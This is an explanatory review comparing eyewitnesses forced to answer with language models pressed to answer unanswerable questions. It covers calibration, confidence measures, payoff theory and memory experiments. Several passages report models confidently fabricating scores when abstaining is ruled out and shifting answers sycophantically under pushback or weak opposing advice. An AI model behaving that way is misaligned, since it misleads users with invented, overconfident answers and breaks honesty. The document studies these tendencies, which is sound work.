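# Pressure to Answer and Confident Confabulation in Eyewitnesses and Language Models

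## What pressure, confabulation and confidence mean here

Confabulation is making up an answer to fill a gap in knowledge or memory, without intending to deceive. In one psychology experiment, a witness has to say where a man was bleeding, although the man was not injured. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) told a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that it must rate a speaker's pain from a transcript that did not mention pain. Both questions are unanswerable, meaning that the respondent cannot know the answer from anything it has seen, read or learned. The respondent answers anyway, and the juror or user who relies on the answer may not know how it was produced.

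Such a question leaves three things to settle: whether to answer, what to answer, and how sure to sound. They are easy to run together. Suppose the witness says "his knee, I suppose, but I'm guessing". The content is wrong, yet a listener has fair warning. If the witness just says "his knee", the content is no worse and the listener is worse off. De and Pavuluri ran into the same problem when they counted how often models declined to answer, which researchers call abstention. Some models that stopped abstaining gave a number and attached very low confidence to it, while others gave a number with high confidence, and a count of abstentions puts both in one pile. So they counted separately the cases of confident fabrication, in which a model invents a score and states a confidence of at least 0.7. (To speak of a model's "decisions" is shorthand. It implies no deliberation, only that these three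 features of the output can vary independently.)

### Four kinds of pressure

Pressure to answer is clearest when there is no permitted way to decline. For example, an interviewer may insist on a guess, a form may have no box for "don't know", or a developer may write in the prompt (the text that a model receives) that abstaining is "not an option". The term also covers milder cases, where declining is allowed but penalized, such as by losing marks in an exam. Any answer relieves the pressure, regardless of its content.

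De and Pavuluri also tried a prompt in which the user puts the pain at about 8 out of 10 and then asks for the model's own number. This is pressure toward an answer, because it favours one reply. An appeal to authority can be either kind of pressure. A doctor might demand some number at once, which is pressure to answer, or vouch for the number 8, which is pressure toward an answer. De and Pavuluri's "authority" prompt is the first kind.

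An objection can also come after the answer, which researchers who study chatbots call pushback. "Are you sure?" doesn't propose a different answer, but it counts against the one already given, so it too is pressure toward an answer. The respondent may have been right the first time, in which case changing the answer doesn't fill a gap in knowledge. A model's tendency to shift toward what the user believes or wants, correct or not, is usually called sycophancy, and both suggestions and pushback can trigger it.

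Confirming feedback is approval given after the answer, as when a detective nods and says "good". It comes too late to change the answer, but it can change how sure the respondent is of it, and perhaps how they later remember having reached it. Confidence inflation is a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy. Eyewitness researchers therefore pay special attention to initial confidence, the confidence a witness states at the first identification test, before anyone has reacted.

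Real questioning mixes these pressures. In another of De and Pavuluri's prompts, the user cites intake notes of significant pain and asks the model to confirm the level. This wording implies that an answer exists and hints that it is high. An experimenter who changes two pressures at once cannot attribute a rise in wrong answers to either one.

### Three uses of "confabulation"

*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on false memory, traces the word "confabulation" to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which was dream-like, from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covered a gap in memory. Later researchers noticed that questioning could prompt the gap-filling kind, which Kopelman named provoked confabulation.

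Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who had been married for 30 years. When asked how long he had been married, he said four months. When asked how he then came to have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. Henry meant what he said, and clinicians sometimes call this "honest lying". *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain damage studies, reports that some patients act on their confabulations, for instance by catching a train to a job they held when young.

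Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to define confabulation. Some definitions require a false belief that resists counter-evidence, while others require only that the claim lack support. Bortolotti prefers the second approach because a person without access to the evidence can still hit on the truth by accident. That seems right, and it matters particularly for forced answers, since a guess that turns out to be correct still lacks support. Healthy people confabulate too. In a study that Bortolotti discusses, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to take the rightmost pair, then explained the choice by qualities such as softness or colour.

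Witnesses forced to answer are a different case, because they usually know at first that they are guessing. Bortolotti holds that people who report what they know to be untrue or ill-grounded are lying, not confabulating. Gudjonsson's definition for police interviews, which *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* adopts, likewise requires that people believe the imaginary experience. By either standard, a witness who says "his knee" when ordered to answer is not confabulating yet. The answer is hardly a lie either, since the interviewer asked for a guess. But the psychologists who run these experiments call the invented content confabulation whether or not the witness believes it at the time.

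Some witnesses who are forced to invent a detail later remember it as something they saw. This false memory is the forced confabulation effect, and it involves a failure of source monitoring, the judgement of where remembered content came from. Henry believed his answer when he gave it, whereas a forced witness knows at first that the detail is made up and may only later come to believe it. The factors that cause this change are separate from those that made the witness guess.

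The term is used much more loosely for language models. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial name for it. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some writers prefer "confabulation" because it doesn't imply malice and because "hallucination" suggests that a model has sensory experiences. Both words come from psychiatry, but using them for a model is not evidence that it has anything like a patient's inner life.

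Other researchers treat confabulation as one kind of hallucination among several, but they define it differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choice of words. Its example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly under identical instructions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer and reserves "confabulation" for those that no rewording or change of sampling settings corrects. If some variation does recover the right answer, the paper calls the error a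 semantic illusion, so the sotorasib error would not count as a confabulation. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, which shows that the usage is still changing.

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore count flat answers such as "his knee" together with hedged ones such as "his knee, but I'm guessing".

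The broad sense of confabulation, a made-up answer that fills a gap and is given without intent to deceive, is the most useful for comparing people with models. It leaves out confident errors made when there is no gap to fill. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then showed that other prompts with the same meaning could produce a wrong answer, sometimes with high certainty.

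### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

Confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model attaches a confidence of 0.8 to a group of answers, about 80% of them should be right (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). Discrimination is the ability to be surer of right answers than of wrong ones.

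Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it gives every answer 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 40 mistakes. If it instead gives each right answer 95% and each wrong one 85%, its discrimination is perfect, since a cut-off at 90% would catch every mistake. But it is poorly calibrated, because none of the answers it gives 85% confidence are right.

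The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin is averaged across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The error is 0 for the model that always gives 60%, and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.37, for the other model. Discrimination is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The second model scores 1 and the first scores 0.5, the reverse of their ranking on calibration.

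AUROC can fail to detect confidence inflation. If approval raised the first model's confidence from 60% to 80% on every answer, its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.20, but its AUROC would not change. A low calibration error on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on unanswerable ones. De and Pavuluri computed calibration error on transcripts in which the speaker gives the pain rating aloud, and needed the separate count of confident fabrications for the rest.

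### How a language model is made

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this training raises the sum of $\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the log-probability of each token given those before it. The objective includes no special response for missing information, so "I don't know" is just another string of words, likely in some contexts and unlikely in others. NIST therefore regards confabulation as a natural result of how these models work.

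A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers next train it on example prompts with suitable replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers then train the model on human preferences. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the process, people rank alternative outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to score outputs as those people would, and developers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

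The reward can also come from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics or coding. A direct check avoids the noise that a learned reward model adds, which *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives as a reason to use one where possible. However, reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts that a model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. If a model never declines to answer during this stage, even a large reward for declining has nothing to reinforce. The later stages also matter more than they used to, since recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

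### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This takes little effort and works with any chatbot, but Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a communication style learned in training, and that it changes with the wording of the prompt.

Researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead read how likely the model was to produce the words of its answer. This measure is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five models on four sets of questions and changed only that text when they read each answer's probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for the answer and a confidence figure.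 The same answers went from looking mostly underconfident to looking overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The scores also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, while the models' stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A claim that internal probability is a better or worse measure than stated confidence therefore means little without the exact prompt.

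A third approach is to ask the question several times and check whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The method cannot catch a mistake that a model makes every time. This is a serious gap for research on forced answers, because a model that gives the same default reply whenever it isn't allowed to decline will look certain.

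The fourth measure of confidence is hedging in the text itself, such as "I am not very sure". It is the closest of the four to what a listener hears from a witness, and the only one that ordinary users see without asking for it. To compare hedges across answers, researchers have to convert them into numbers, and the comparison depends heavily on how they do so. Wang and Zhang give the example of scoring "I am not very sure" as 0.3. Kim and colleagues avoid numbers and count any answer as confident unless it openly expresses doubt.

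## Theory: when pressure should add errors and when it should add confidence

People answering questions from memory can usually choose whether to answer. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) divide that choice into two steps. The person first takes the best answer that comes to mind and estimates the probability that it is right (monitoring). They then give the answer only if the estimate reaches a criterion, the lowest probability they consider worth acting on (control). If nothing plausible comes to mind, the best candidate is a wild guess with an estimated probability of about 0. This is usually the case when an honest respondent faces an unanswerable question.

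The criterion follows from the payoffs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and declining scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L.$$

This beats declining when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a loss of 1 point the criterion is 0.5, and with a loss of 10 it rises to about 0.91. With no loss it is 0, because a guess might win a point and cannot cost one, so the best policy is to answer everything. (Some researchers think language models learn to guess because so many tests score them this way.)

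Pressure to answer lowers the payoff for declining. If declining loses $c$ points, answering is the better choice when $p > (L-c)/(1+L)$. With $L = 1$, a half-point penalty for declining lowers the criterion from 0.5 to 0.25. Once that penalty equals the penalty for a wrong answer, the criterion is 0 and any guess is worth giving. A ban on declining has the same effect as a very large $c$.

### Ten answers, free and forced

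Suppose a witness has ten candidate answers and accurately estimates their probabilities of being right as 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a criterion of 0.5, the witness gives the first five answers. On average, 4.15 of them are right and 0.85 are wrong. If the witness states each estimate honestly, their mean confidence is 0.83.

If the interviewer insists on answers to all ten, the five extra answers add an expected 1.1 right and 3.9 wrong. Expected errors rise from 0.85 to 4.75, and mean confidence, if reported honestly, falls to 0.525. The witness is still as well calibrated as before, because 52.5% of the answers are right. Forcing alone therefore adds errors but should lower confidence, so if confidence rises, something other than forcing must have raised it.

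For example, suppose something raises every estimate by 0.15, up to a ceiling of 1, but the witness knows no more than before.

| Condition | Answers given | Expected right | Expected wrong | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to decline, criterion 0.5 | 5 | 4.15 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Declining costs half a point, criterion 0.25 | 7 | 4.85 | 2.15 | 0.69 |
| Forced to answer | 10 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 0.525 |
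| Free to decline, estimates raised by 0.15 | 6 | 4.55 | 1.45 | 0.875 |
| Forced to answer, estimates raised by 0.15 | 10 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 0.655 |

Inflated estimates can produce errors without any pressure, because a poor answer can then pass the criterion. In the last row, forced witnesses with inflated estimates have an average confidence of 0.655, well below the 0.83 of witnesses who were free to decline. Comparing only these averages would suggest that forcing had made people more modest. Experimenters can detect the inflation only by comparing confidence with the share of answers that are right, or with confidence in the same answers when the cause of the inflation is absent.

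### Students and language models with the option to skip

Koriat and Goldsmith tested their account on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions. In the first round, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. In the second round, they could skip questions. They gained one shekel for each right answer, but some lost one shekel for each wrong answer while others lost ten.

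Among students who had to produce their own answers rather than choose from a list, 46.7% of forced answers were right. When they could skip questions, 76.4% of their answers were right under the small penalty and 88.1% under the large one. On 60 questions, students got about 28 right and 32 wrong when forced to answer, compared with 23 right and 7 wrong when they could skip under the small penalty. As in the ten-answer example, forcing students to answer added a few right answers and many more wrong ones.

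The confidence ratings also fit the theory. In the forced round, students gave an average rating of 0.89 to answers they later chose to give and 0.29 to those they later withheld. The average across all the forced recall answers was 0.50, close to the share that were right. These students had to guess, but nobody reacted to their guesses, and they were hardly overconfident.

A single cut-off for each student accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. The estimated cut-offs averaged 0.61 under the small penalty and 0.84 under the large one, compared with 0.50 and 0.91 from the formula. The students therefore raised their cut-offs when the penalty was larger, but by less than the payoffs warranted. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also used equal gains and losses, and found that money affected how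 often people declined to answer far less than the offer of AI advice did.

The option to decline helps only to the extent that people can monitor the accuracy of their own answers. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith included "deceptive" questions, such as the capital of Australia, to which many people confidently reply Sydney. Forced answers to these were right 11.8% of the time, yet mean confidence was 0.32. When students could skip questions, accuracy rose only to 21.0%, compared with 75.0% on standard questions. They applied about the same criterion to both kinds of question, but on the deceptive ones their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Letting a witness say "I don't know" will not remove errors of this kind.

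An unsure witness can also give a more general answer instead of declining. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the account to cover how general or precise an answer is, which they call its grain size. A witness unsure of "his knee" might safely say "somewhere on his leg". An interviewer who insists on the exact spot removes that option as well.

Language models show a similar two-step pattern. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. When it had to choose, it got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. They then added an option to abstain, with a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, measured beforehand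 from its internal probabilities, was 77%. With the option to abstain, both right and wrong answers fell by more than half.

To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the same researchers altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it answered, adding or subtracting the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence, and accuracy on the questions answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This resembles the table's fourth row, where confidence rises without more knowledge and wrong answers increase as a result. They attributed about two-thirds of the effect to the shift in confidence and about a quarter to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention.

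However, a model's criterion can be hard to set in words. Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt that had worked on GPT-4o to tell Gemma to abstain when its confidence was below a stated level. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%, and they tried 20 paraphrases to find a better wording. A developer who writes "say so if you are not sure" may change the criterion much less than intended.

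### Approval, objections and Bayes' rule

Confirming feedback is the most obvious candidate for the missing cause of inflation, but a respondent who becomes surer after approval need not be making a mistake. Suppose a witness is 60% sure of an answer, and a detective who judges such answers correctly 80% of the time says "good". The detective would approve a right answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so by Bayes' rule the witness's confidence should become

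$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.86.$$

If the detective objects instead, it should fall to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot facing pushback, so a changed answer is evidence of sycophancy only if the change was too large for the information in the objection.

How much a witness should learn from hearing "good" depends on how selectively the detective says it. If the detective approves 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, "good" should raise the witness's confidence only from 60% to 66%. If the detective says "good" to everything, it should not raise confidence at all. Witnesses rarely know these rates. A witness who believes such an indiscriminate detective is 80% accurate will go from 60% to 86%. The reasoning is valid, but the premise is false, so the whole rise is confidence inflation.

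Even when the update is justified, it creates a problem for anyone listening. Suppose a juror starts at even odds. The witness's own 60% confidence amounts to odds of 1.5 to 1, and the detective's opinion multiplies them by 4, giving 6 to 1, or 86%. But if the witness testifies to being 86% sure and the detective then testifies separately, a juror who treats the two as independent multiplies 6 by 4 and gets 24 to 1, or 96%, which counts the detective's opinion twice. If the detective was wrong, the witness's testimony now reinforces the error instead of helping the juror catch it. Recording the witness's confidence before the detective reacts avoids this double counting.

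If the added confidence comes from feedback, it should appear only after the questioner approves an answer, and it should be greater when the respondent trusts the questioner. Approval should raise confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

For models, the Bayesian calculation gives an exact standard of comparison. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of various cities. They then told Gemma what a second, fictitious model had chosen and how accurate that model supposedly was. Gemma's confidence moved 1.1 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes when the second model agreed, and 2.6 times as far when it disagreed.

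On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time carries no information, so it should not change a model's answer or its confidence. Yet when the researchers described opposing advice as 50% accurate, Gemma switched its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. In a model like this, objections should reduce warranted confidence more than approval increases unwarranted confidence.

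### Commitment and the wish to look competent

In those trials the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it. When they displayed the answer, Gemma's confidence in it rose by about 0.21, and the share of trials in which Gemma changed its answer fell from 32.5% to 13.1%. Gemma drew on the same knowledge both times, so displaying the first answer added no evidence that it was correct.

When the researchers planted a wrong answer to a trivial question about which of two numbers was even, Gemma gave a different answer in 74.5% of trials, so it was not merely copying. But unlike that question, an unanswerable one has no right answer to return to, so a model could become more confident in an invented answer that stays visible in the conversation.

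People may have a comparable bias. *Reasons for Confidence* proposes that overconfidence can arise because people give more weight to evidence for their chosen answer than to evidence against it. If so, people should become more confident once they commit to an answer, even if nobody approves it, and this increase should be smaller if they have to write down the relevant evidence before choosing. This qualifies the conclusion that forcing lowers confidence. Forcing adds weak answers, which lowers average confidence, but it also makes people commit to those answers, which could raise their confidence in each one. The Haifa students' ratings suggest that the second effect is small when people know they are guessing and nobody challenges them.

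A wish to look competent could change what people say without changing what they believe. Payoffs that depend only on whether an answer is right give people no reason to report their confidence honestly. A penalty based on stated confidence can give them one. If a respondent who states confidence $c$ loses $(1-c)^2$ points when right and $c^2$ when wrong, the expected loss is smallest at $c = p$, where $p$ is the respondent's private probability of being right. Hardly any interview or chat has such a rule, and people often approve of a confident manner. Stated confidence should then exceed private confidence, and the gap should narrow when confident errors are penalized.

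Something similar can happen in a model without any wish to impress. If training rewards replies that sound sure, the model's stated confidence may rise while its answers still vary from one sample to the next. Measuring both stated confidence and variation across samples would distinguish a change in tone from a change in the answer's stability.

### Ease of recall and source monitoring

People also judge an answer partly by how easily it comes to mind. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) argue that this is reasonable, since what a person retrieves quickly now usually comes quickly later too. But earlier exposure to an answer can also make it come to mind easily. Koriat and Goldsmith describe an experiment in which Kelley and Lindsay exposed people to possible answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. People retrieved those answers more easily and were more confident in them,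 whether or not the answers were right. Chandler (1994) found that seeing extra pictures similar to the ones they had studied made people more confident but less accurate on a later memory test.

Repeating a forced answer should therefore make it easier to recall and increase the witness's confidence in it, even if every interviewer stays neutral. The increase should depend on the number of repetitions. A language model's weights do not change while it talks to users, so the effect should not build up across conversations unless a memory feature carries the text over. Within a single conversation, however, each repetition adds text that the next answer depends on.

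Ease affects how sure a witness is of an answer, but it does not explain how an invention could come to feel like something the witness saw. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework that addresses this question. As Johnson and Mitchell explain in their encyclopedia entry on the framework, a memory carries no label giving its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's features. Memories of perceived events tend to have more detail of sight, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of mental effort, such as deliberately forming an image. There are exceptions, since the memory of a vivid dream can have more detail than the memory of a real event.

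People make most such judgements quickly, but sometimes they check more deliberately, as when someone clearly remembers Frank talking at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town. Errors become more likely when two sources resemble each other, when attention is divided, or when the person has little time or sets a low standard for the judgement. The same process produces both accurate and mistaken attributions, so a false memory does not require a separate fault.

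The witness who had to say where an uninjured man was bleeding may come up with "his knee" by picturing blood on the leg of a man the witness really saw, which gives the invented detail a real setting. The witness can still recognize the detail as invented by remembering having had to make it up. If that memory fades before the picture does, the witness may sincerely report having seen the blood. On this account, false memories should be more common after a delay and when the invented detail is vivid and fits the real event. A test that asks where each detail came from should reduce them. *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) reports that source errors also increase when people go over their memories repeatedly without considering the source.

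Confirming feedback may also lead witnesses to think back over what they invented, which would add the sort of detail that real memories have, according to a proposal described in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, a meta-analysis by Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023). They found that voluntary inventions led to more false memories than forced ones, and suggest that the voluntary ones contained more perceptual detail to begin with. Another explanation, from the monitoring and control account, is that people who could have said "I don't know" offered only inventions that passed their criterion for answering, so they may have half believed them from the start.

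Source monitoring applies to language models only by analogy. A chatbot has no memory of mental effort, but the text of the conversation normally shows who wrote each message and whether the user demanded a guess. If a summary keeps the answer "his knee" but drops the demand, nothing in the remaining text shows that the answer was invented. A model would then probably rely on the answer more than it would with the full exchange available.

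### Losing the hedge

The last candidate requires no change in the respondent. The witness says "his knee, I suppose, but I'm guessing", the officer writes "knee", and anyone who reads the file sees no sign of doubt. Even a file without confidence ratings can mislead, because readers normally assume that a witness who didn't know the answer would have said so. In the ten-answer example, a reader who assumes the witness was free to decline would expect 83% of the recorded answers to be right. If the interviewer had demanded all ten answers, 52.5% would be right.

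Software can do this to a model's answers too. A program may require a pain score from 0 to 10 and store only the number, without recording any uncertainty the model expressed or that the prompt ruled out abstaining. If the extra confidence comes from these omissions, recording the question and the full answer should remove it. The witness or model should also be no more confident when asked again than the first time.

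## Experiments that force witnesses to answer

The question about where an uninjured man was bleeding comes from an experiment that the psychologist Maria Zaragoza and colleagues published in 2001. Everyone in the forced group faced the same demand for an answer, and only the interviewer's reaction to the answers varied, so the design separates the effect of approval from the effect of forcing.

Participants watched a film clip, and an interviewer then questioned them about it. Some questions were about things the clip had shown, while others, which the researchers call false-event questions, were about things that never happened in it. The interviewer told participants to answer every question, guessing if they had to, and responded to each invented answer with either neutral feedback ("knee, OK") or confirming feedback ("That's right, knee is the correct answer").

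A week later, the participants took a memory test in which they had to say whether they had seen various things in the clip. The researchers first warned them that the interviewer had asked about some things that weren't in the clip. Without that warning, a participant might say yes out of trust in the interviewer, without remembering the event.

Another 30 people were free to decline, and none of them answered any of the false-event questions. The wrong answers in the forced group therefore came from pressure to answer. Forced participants resisted aloud 42% of the time before complying, for instance by protesting that they had seen no such thing.

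On the later test, participants said yes to 8% of false details that were new to them. Against this baseline, they said yes to 26% of their own inventions after neutral feedback and 38% after confirming feedback, which is still less than half. So witnesses can come to accept an invented answer without the interviewer's approval, though approval makes this more common.

On a scale that goes up to 10, confidence averaged 3.9 after neutral feedback and 5.0 after confirming feedback. This is confidence inflation, since approval made people surer of something false, but their average confidence was still only about halfway up the scale. A few witnesses may have become highly certain, and a court would have most reason to worry about them.

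One to two months after the interview, participants described the clip in their own words, and they were more likely to mention invented details that the interviewer had confirmed. This is a harder test than the first because nobody mentions the invented detail to the witness, so a habit of saying yes can't explain the result.

Participants were less likely to accept an invention they had openly resisted making, but only if the interviewer's feedback was neutral rather than confirming. Participants chose when to resist, so the resistance itself may not have protected them. They may have protested most when nothing plausible came to mind, and an implausible invention is easier to recognize later as invented. The finding should still worry anyone who reads interview transcripts, because an early "I didn't see that" is a much weaker sign that the witness will keep guesses and memories apart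 if the interviewer then confirms the guess.

Approval could change the witness's memory or only what the witness believes. A person might come to picture blood on the man's knee, or might conclude without picturing it that there must have been blood, because the interviewer said so. *Increasing false recognition rates with confirmatory feedback* (2003) addresses this question with a different procedure. An interviewer encouraged people to make up an account that fitted false information about a video, then affirmed some of their answers. Riesthuis and colleagues, who reviewed the experiments on approval, report that this one also found more false recognition after confirming feedback. It did not examine confidence, so the evidence that approval raises confidence in invented answers comes mainly from Zaragoza's group.

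### Children, repeated interviews and whole invented events

The procedure goes back to Ackil and Zaragoza (1998), who compared children aged 6 to 7, children aged 8 to 10, and college students. Participants watched nine minutes of the film *Looking for Miracles* and were then interviewed about it. One group had to answer every question, while a control group was told to answer only when certain. In a later test, participants answered separately whether they had discussed a detail in the interview and whether they had seen it in the video, so they could report talking about it without claiming to have seen it.

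Participants of all ages claimed to have seen some of what they had invented, but the effect was much smaller in the college students than in the children. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2014) found it only in 6- to 8-year-olds, not in 10- to 12-year-olds or adults. This is not surprising, because younger children are generally more suggestible, but it makes the size of the effect in adults less certain than Zaragoza's experiments imply.

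Witnesses in real investigations often tell their story more than once, so Hanba and Zaragoza (2007) studied how an interviewer's approval affects answers across repeated interviews. Participants whose invented answers had met with approval were more likely to repeat them, and they did so faster and expressed less doubt. Someone who heard only the later interview would normally count this speed, confidence and consistency in the witness's favour, but here they reflect an interviewer's approval of a guess.

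Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) tested whether people would also come to remember a whole invented event, rather than only a small detail like a bleeding knee. Participants watched a clip in which a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance, falls and knocks food off a table. The interviewer falsely told them that someone had played a prank on her, and required them to say what the prank was, who played it and how.

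After one week, participants who had invented a prank reported it more often than controls on a recognition test, but the difference came mainly from people who had not been warned about the false questions. Among those who had been warned, it was not statistically significant. After eight weeks, when participants recalled the clip freely, the effect was robust with or without a warning. It even appeared in people who had correctly rejected their own invention at one week. A witness who can tell a guess from a memory soon after the interview may therefore be unable to do so by the time of a trial.

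The two tests differed in form as well as timing, so the delay may not account for the whole change. But when Chrobak and Zaragoza (2013) tested people after six weeks, they found false memories of whole events with both free recall and recognition, which makes the form of the test a less likely explanation. They also proposed that people tend to keep an invention that explains what they really saw, as a prank explains why the counsellor fell. According to theories of source monitoring, the memory of having made the story up may also fade in the meantime.

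Rich and colleagues tested whether approval increases false recall of whole invented events. In two experiments, they made participants invent events to explain something they had witnessed, and gave either neutral or confirming feedback. A week later, participants who had received confirming feedback included more of their inventions in their own free accounts. In the second experiment, the researchers warned participants about the misleading interview before asking for the account, and approval still increased false recall. Overall false recall was somewhat lower than in the first experiment, which had no warning, but a comparison between separate experiments is weak evidence that the warning helped.

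Chrobak and Zaragoza had found little false memory after one week in people they had warned. Approval may cause false memories that would otherwise take weeks to develop to appear sooner, although Rich and colleagues compared kinds of feedback, not lengths of delay.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

If forcing produces the inventions, letting witnesses decline should prevent most of them. In *Interviewing witnesses* (2007), Pezdek, Sperry and Owens tested this by showing people a video of a carjacking and asking them 16 answerable questions and 6 unanswerable ones, such as what logo was on the suspect's shirt, which had none. Only one of the two groups could reply "don't know". A week later, everyone answered the same questions again, with "don't know" allowed for both groups.

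People were less likely to stick with an answer they had been forced to invent than with one they had volunteered. This comparison covers only people who gave an answer, so it doesn't show that forcing does less harm than letting people guess freely. Riesthuis and colleagues point out that Pezdek's team left many participants in the voluntary group out of the analysis because they had declined to answer, and these are the people whom a "don't know" option protects.

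In a hypothetical example, an interviewer forces 100 witnesses to name the logo, and 25 of them still report their invented answer a week later. Another 100 witnesses are allowed to decline. Only 20 of them name a logo, and 8 of those still report it a week later. The voluntary answers are more likely to persist, at 40% against 25%, but forcing produces about three times as many lasting errors. An investigator deciding whether to insist on an answer should therefore compare the totals, while one who already has a volunteered answer should not be reassured that it was unforced.

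Pezdek's team also found that people who gave the same answer to an unanswerable question twice were more confident the second time, whether or not they had been forced to answer the first time. Their confidence rose without anyone approving the answer, which fits the idea that repetition raises confidence by making an answer easier to recall.

Part of the rise in confidence may occur because people who become less confident stop repeating their answers, though. Suppose ten people each guess with 20% confidence, and a week later five have risen to 30% and five have fallen to 10%. If only the first five repeat their guess and the rest say "don't know", the average confidence in repeated answers rises from 20% to 30%, while the average across all ten people is still 20%. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need to ask everyone at the second interview to rate their confidence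 in their original answer, including those who no longer want to give it.

An interviewer who suggests an answer adds pressure to give that answer. In *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated*, Pezdek, Lam and Sperry found that people were more likely to repeat a forced answer if the question had suggested it than if they had made it up themselves. One reason they offer is that people have no memory of inventing a suggested answer.

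Ackil and Zaragoza (2011) compared interviewers' suggestions with answers that witnesses had invented after openly resisting. Suggestions led to more false memories on a test that asked for the source of each detail, but the resisted inventions led to more when witnesses told the story in their own words. A witness who protests before guessing may therefore still repeat the guess in a later statement, which is how police usually take evidence.

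Permission to decline is also weaker in practice than it looks in Zaragoza's group of 30. According to *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, a paper comparing people's own fabrications with outside suggestions, the controls in the original 1998 study were told to answer only if sure and not to guess. Those instructions are much stronger than an option to say "don't know". Most real interviews neither forbid guessing nor require it, so comparing those two extremes will exaggerate the difference an ordinary interviewer makes by insisting.

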